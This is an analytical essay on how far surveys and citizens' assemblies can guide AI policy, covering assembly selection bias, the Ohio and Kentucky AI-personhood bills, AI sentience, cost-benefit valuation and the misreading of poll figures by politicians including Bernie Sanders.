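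Even a well-run lottery can produce an unrepresentative group, because many people who are invited don't attend. Only 9.4% of those YouGov first interviewed for the Meta event completed it. In Germany, participants and the control group differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before any discussion, probably because 60% of those invited didn't take part. In the Swiss project, 7% of people willing to attend placed themselves on the political right, compared with 11% of everyone surveyed. The weighted lottery raised that share to 8%, but it couldn't correct for unmeasured traits, such as whether people enjoy debating with strangers.

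The organisers' influence is harder to measure. Events backed by AI companies and the assembly run by an AI research centre left people more favourable to AI, while the talk by a prominent critic left them more worried. Learning about a useful technology may naturally make people like it more, and some participants in the Meta event tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys. But organisers also decide what to discuss. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and where users see the most value in them, but doesn't include whether companies should build more powerful agents.

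One of the Swiss assembly's 20 proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL among the suggested recipients. EPFL's AI Center had organised and partly funded the assembly, and one of its professors spoke on each of the first two days. Members gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but they couldn't easily have noticed what a briefing left out. Organisers could test how much the choice of author affects members' conclusions by randomly giving half the groups a briefing written by an AI company and the other half one written by its critics.

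Group pressure depends on who takes part. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people in Colorado discuss climate change and two other political issues in groups of mostly like-minded neighbours. Liberal groups generally became more liberal and conservative groups more conservative. But Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, which used mixed groups and balanced briefings, and found no regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or for socially advantaged members to pull the others towards their views. Several of these researchers run deliberative polls themselves, so an independent check would be valuable.

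Good deliberation is also expensive. Climate Assembly UK spent about £520,000 on 108 members, nearly £5,000 each. A government couldn't repeat that every few months as AI changed, though it might do so before passing a major law.

Deliberation can also produce conclusions that the wider public rejects. In 2007, an assembly in the Canadian province of Ontario voted 94 to 8 for a new electoral system, but only 37% of voters supported it in a referendum. In Ireland, by contrast, an assembly recommended liberalising the abortion law, and in 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. An assembly's verdict on sentient AI would therefore be a poor predictor of a referendum result.

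The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens who never heard an assembly's discussions have no good reason to defer to it. Birch replies that elected politicians can have good reason to defer when society already agrees on a goal, such as taking proportionate steps to avoid causing suffering, but not on which steps are proportionate. A panel could not settle compulsory veganism, one of Lafont's examples, because it is too far from anything society agrees on. Another answer to Lafont is to give everyone the panel's reasons. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have studied ballot measures for several days and written a page about each for the official voters' pamphlet. John Gastil and colleagues found that people who read the page on a 2010 measure for longer prison sentences were less likely to support the measure.

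A pollster could do the same with AI by giving a random half of a survey sample a panel's one-page statement on a proposed ban. If readers moved towards the panel's view, its reasons could persuade people who hadn't taken part in its discussions. If they didn't, a legislator who adopted the panel's advice would still have to persuade the public.

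## Which AI questions should public opinion settle?

Suppose a perfect survey found that 90% of Americans believed no AI system could ever be sentient. A legislator would know what Americans believed, but not whether they were right. However well a survey is designed, how much authority a majority has depends partly on whether the question is about a fact, a value or a policy.

### What a majority can decide

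Some lawmakers have tried to settle by statute whether AI systems are sentient. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from becoming legal persons. The declaration would apply for all purposes under Ohio law, according to Meeker's *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* (2025).

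Legislators can decide what counts as a legal person, because the law creates that status. Corporations have it, though they feel nothing. Legislators can't decide whether a system is able to suffer, but the practical aim of Ohio's proposed ban on AI personhood doesn't require them to. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Ohio Capital Journal, 2025) describes that aim as stopping people from escaping liability by blaming an AI. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports a similar plan by Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel. That law would confirm that AI isn't a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability, and a legislature can decide both.

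Britain looked at the scientific evidence before it legislated on animal sentience. In 2021 a team led by Birch reviewed the science on octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and the government then added them to its animal sentience bill. The resulting 2022 Act set up a committee to examine how policies affect sentient animals. Rost (2026) treats the Act as a precedent in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, which scores how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for sentient AI.

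The mathematical argument for letting majorities judge facts relies on two assumptions we can't make about AI sentience. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a large group will usually get the answer right if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and they make their mistakes independently. If 1,001 people each have a 52% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but if each has a 48% chance, that falls to about 10%. Nobody knows whether people are more likely to be right than wrong about AI sentience, and their mistakes aren't independent, because they use the same few chatbots and watch the same films.

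Questions about values differ from factual ones because no experiment can answer them. If experts put the chance that a system can suffer at 5%, people must still decide whether that is high enough to justify protecting it. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration, and the public's median answer was 67%. People can still argue that this is too high, since most would check a box before crushing it if there were a 10% chance of a kitten inside.

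Policy questions involve both facts and values, so a majority can be wrong about the facts and still be entitled to its view on the values. If people opposed a safety rule only because they wrongly thought it would shut down every chatbot, a legislator would have good reason to correct that mistake before giving weight to their opposition.

### Reasons to follow the public

Laws about AI bind people who disagree about values, and no qualification entitles anyone to overrule everyone else. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a society publicly treats such people as equals by making decisions democratically. This argument supports the authority of elections and referendums more than that of surveys, because survey respondents don't make a decision and most citizens are never asked. A legislator who votes against the majority view in a poll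 hasn't overturned a democratic decision, though she may have to explain her vote at the next election.

Consent is another reason to let the public decide how much AI risk to accept. A company that builds a system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe puts everyone at risk, while much of the profit goes to its shareholders. We generally let people take risks with their own lives that they may not impose on others. Asking the public is the nearest practical substitute for getting each person's permission. It is imperfect, because 60% of people can't consent for the other 40%, but requiring unanimity would let one person veto any technology.

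The public also knows things that experts miss. After radioactive rain from Chernobyl fell on Cumbria, in north-west England, in 1986, government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks. On some farms they lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had assumed the radioactive caesium would behave as it does in clay, although much of the land was acidic peat, and had overlooked what farmers knew about how their sheep grazed. People living near a data center may similarly know more than its planners about noise or water shortages, though this experience doesn't help them estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. A survey can collect such local knowledge by asking residents what they have noticed, which is more useful here than asking whether they approve.

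Finally, unpopular rules are hard to enforce and easy to repeal. Enforcement depends more on public support when a rule applies to many people. Inspectors can enforce a rule about training the largest AI models by watching a few companies, but a rule against abusing chatbots would need the cooperation of millions of people in their own homes.

### Who is missing from the sample

If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, national surveys about AI catastrophe leave out most of the people who should be consulted. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfect American poll about extinction would exclude about 96% of the people at risk, along with everyone who might be born later. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. No government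 will do that, but legislators can at least keep in mind who is missing from the polls.

Public opinion surveys also leave out AI systems. If some of them have interests, rules about their treatment affect them more than anyone else. Interviewing them wouldn't fix the omission, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves. A chatbot that says it doesn't mind being switched off may only be repeating what its training rewarded.

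Majorities have often been wrong about who deserves equal treatment. In Gallup polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, 20% in 1968, 48% in 1991 and 94% in 2021. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in 1967, when most Americans still disapproved. Gallup's wording changed a little, but the early polls probably measured opinion quite well. If the Court had deferred to them, the bans would have stayed in place for decades.

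This history is evidence for putting some protections beyond the reach of a majority, as constitutions do. It isn't evidence for trusting experts over the public, since many prominent scientists of the early twentieth century supported eugenics. It also doesn't show that AI systems are the next group to deserve equal treatment. Interracial couples were obviously people and could say what they wanted, whereas much of the dispute about AI is over whether AI systems can be wronged at all. Protecting machines that feel nothing would also be a mistake, and possibly a dangerous one if it made a harmful system harder to shut down.

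### Do experts know better?

Birch argues that experts have no special authority on values. They also disagree about AI consciousness. Rost describes a 2023 assessment in which Patrick Butlin and colleagues compared AI systems with six scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that future ones could be. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini applied one of those theories and argued that some AI agents might already be conscious. Citizens could reasonably ask why they should defer to experts who disagree with each other.

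One view is that disagreement among experts makes the facts less certain but doesn't make every opinion equally good. Experts have to give reasons that other people can check, while the public may be judging mostly by appearances. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, while most AI researchers didn't. Companies could also push opinion either way by making their chatbots sound more or less emotional.

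Self-interest affects these judgements too. In 2010 Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave some people dried beef to eat and others nuts. Those who ate the beef then showed less moral concern for animals and thought a cow less deserving of it. People who rely on cheap AI have a similar reason to believe that it feels nothing, while people attached to a companion chatbot have a reason to believe that it has feelings. Experts have interests as well, since many AI researchers work for companies that would have to pay to comply with any welfare rules.

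### Whom the public would put in charge

People don't seem to want to settle the technical questions themselves. In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. Asked who should write the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% companies working together and 16% each company separately. People could choose more than one answer to each question. The reported answers about who should write the rules don't include independent experts, so these results don't show that people trust experts only with testing.

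Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth, although the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can do put them first. Whether to develop such systems is partly a question of values, so many people would apparently give scientists more authority than Birch would.

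In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most public respondents rated the views of technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and AI ethics researchers as very or extremely important in determining whether an AI system has subjective experience. The AI researchers surveyed agreed.

There is less agreement about who should regulate AI. In a poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully, but voters were divided over who should regulate it. In another poll, by Fox News, 54% gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for dealing with AI, 51% the federal government and 39% the states. A government that wanted to follow public opinion on who should decide would find clear support for independent testing, but not for any one regulator.

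### Moral convictions in cost-benefit analysis

Governments often compare a policy's costs and benefits in money, and contingent valuation can bring people's moral views into the calculation. The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks this misunderstands what a moral view is. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) he describes asking students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed visiting the resort and few wanted to backpack in the valley, yet nearly all thought building the resort would be wrong.

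Sagoff concludes that people have preferences as consumers and judgements as citizens. Someone who thinks it is wrong to create machines that suffer is making a claim that other people can dispute with reasons, not expressing a consumer preference, and it doesn't become false because her opponents would pay more. Adding up what people would pay also gives rich people's convictions more weight. One millionaire who would pay $5,000 to stop a policy outweighs 100 people who would each pay $40 to keep it, although they would win a vote by 100 to 1.

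Defenders of contingent valuation can reply, as Carson did about wilderness, that refusing to name a figure doesn't remove the need to choose. The yes-or-no format also treats respondents as citizens, since it asks how they would vote on a law that everyone would pay for. But the economist Karine Nyborg pointed out in 2000 that some respondents may state what a policy is worth to themselves, while others state what they think it is worth to society. The sum of those answers has no clear meaning. Analysts also often leave out respondents who refuse to put a price on a principle, and these may be the people with the strongest convictions.

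Including people's concern for others in a total of benefits can count the same benefit twice. Suppose a safety device is worth $40 to Ben but would cost him $50, and his friend Anna says she values his safety at $20. Her $20 should be added to his $40 only if she cares about Ben's safety in particular, whatever he thinks it is worth. If she instead wants him to be better off by his own standards, she has no reason to want the device, because it would leave him $10 worse off. Adding her $20 anyway would bring the benefits to $60 and make the device wrongly appear worth buying. Paul Milgrom raised this objection to contingent valuation in 1993, in the volume of Exxon-sponsored research that Hausman edited.

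The objection is weaker for AI welfare, because AI systems don't pay taxes, so a sympathetic person has no cost to them to subtract. But if an analyst counts only what humans would pay, a machine's suffering counts only as much as people mind it. Sympathy for sentient AI has fallen in the AIMS surveys, so the same suffering might have counted for less in 2026 than in 2021. If the analyst also values the machine's suffering separately, adding human sympathy may count some of it twice.

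Hostility toward AI is even harder to handle, because if sympathy for AI counts as a benefit of protecting it, consistency suggests that dislike of AI should count as a cost. The economist John Harsanyi thought analysts should exclude malicious preferences, but deciding which preferences are malicious requires a moral judgement that a survey can't provide. Analysts could avoid much of this trouble by reporting the public's moral views alongside the cost-benefit figures instead of converting those views into money.

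### How people have used the surveys

Politicians, journalists and researchers who cite AI surveys often quote the numbers correctly but draw conclusions about something the survey didn't measure. For example, a Fox News article on the Ohio personhood bill cites a marketing firm's finding that 16% of chatbot users had wondered whether the AI they were talking to was sentient, and presents this kind of attachment as a warning sign for lawmakers. But people who wonder whether an AI is sentient don't necessarily believe it is. Even a widespread belief in AI sentience would be a reason to inform people about the evidence, not to settle the question by law.

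When Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and the public about AI systems that respondents were confident had subjective experience, more people agreed than disagreed with some protections, such as respect and legal protection. Both groups were divided on protecting the welfare of such systems for their own sake. Rost cites the survey as showing that both groups "support welfare protections for potentially sentient AI". The results only partly support this, since the question didn't cover systems that merely might have subjective experience. Rost also mentions support for early safeguards, but the survey statement about them didn't specify whom they would protect.

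Senator Bernie Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an article for the *Wall Street Journal*, used several figures from the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll to argue for a national moratorium on new AI data centers until strong safeguards are in place. One of them, that 74% think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI, supports the general case for new laws. Others are weaker:

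- **65% oppose new data centers in their community.** Given a list of three possible reasons, 72% of these opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Someone with those objections might accept a data center elsewhere.
- **55% think AI will do more harm than good.** The question was about people's day-to-day lives. On health care, the public was almost evenly split, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good.
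- **5% think the people leading AI development represent their interests.** The poll's breakdown by knowledge of AI implies that around 45% said they didn't know enough to answer, so the other 95% weren't all critics.

In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said that "75% of Americans agree" with the push for a moratorium, according to Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says He Was Labeled 'Radical,' 'Crazy' and an Extremist* (2026). The figure came from a survey of 2,045 registered voters, but NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that it measured opposition to a new data center near where they live. A different poll asked about both, and KFGO reports that 34% opposed a data center near their home while 49% supported a moratorium. The consulting firm behind that poll advises AI companies, which may be a reason to distrust its low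 figure for local opposition. But the 15-point gap shows why a politician can't treat answers to one question as answers to the other.

Sanders has also cited a finding that 97% of Americans want rules for AI safety and accused Congress of ignoring them, according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. The 97% matches the Gallup survey described by Vigers and Lall, but it includes people who would let companies write the rules. The 54% who wanted the government to write them is more relevant to the claim that Congress should act. The 80% in the same survey who wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, would have supported Sanders's case better.

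The survey that most closely matches a proposal appeared in September 2026, when Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that 68% of US voters supported a specific bill. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The survey is much better evidence about this bill than a poll on local data centers would be, but it doesn't show how many of those voters would still support the bill if Congress dropped either the permanent ban or the temporary pause.
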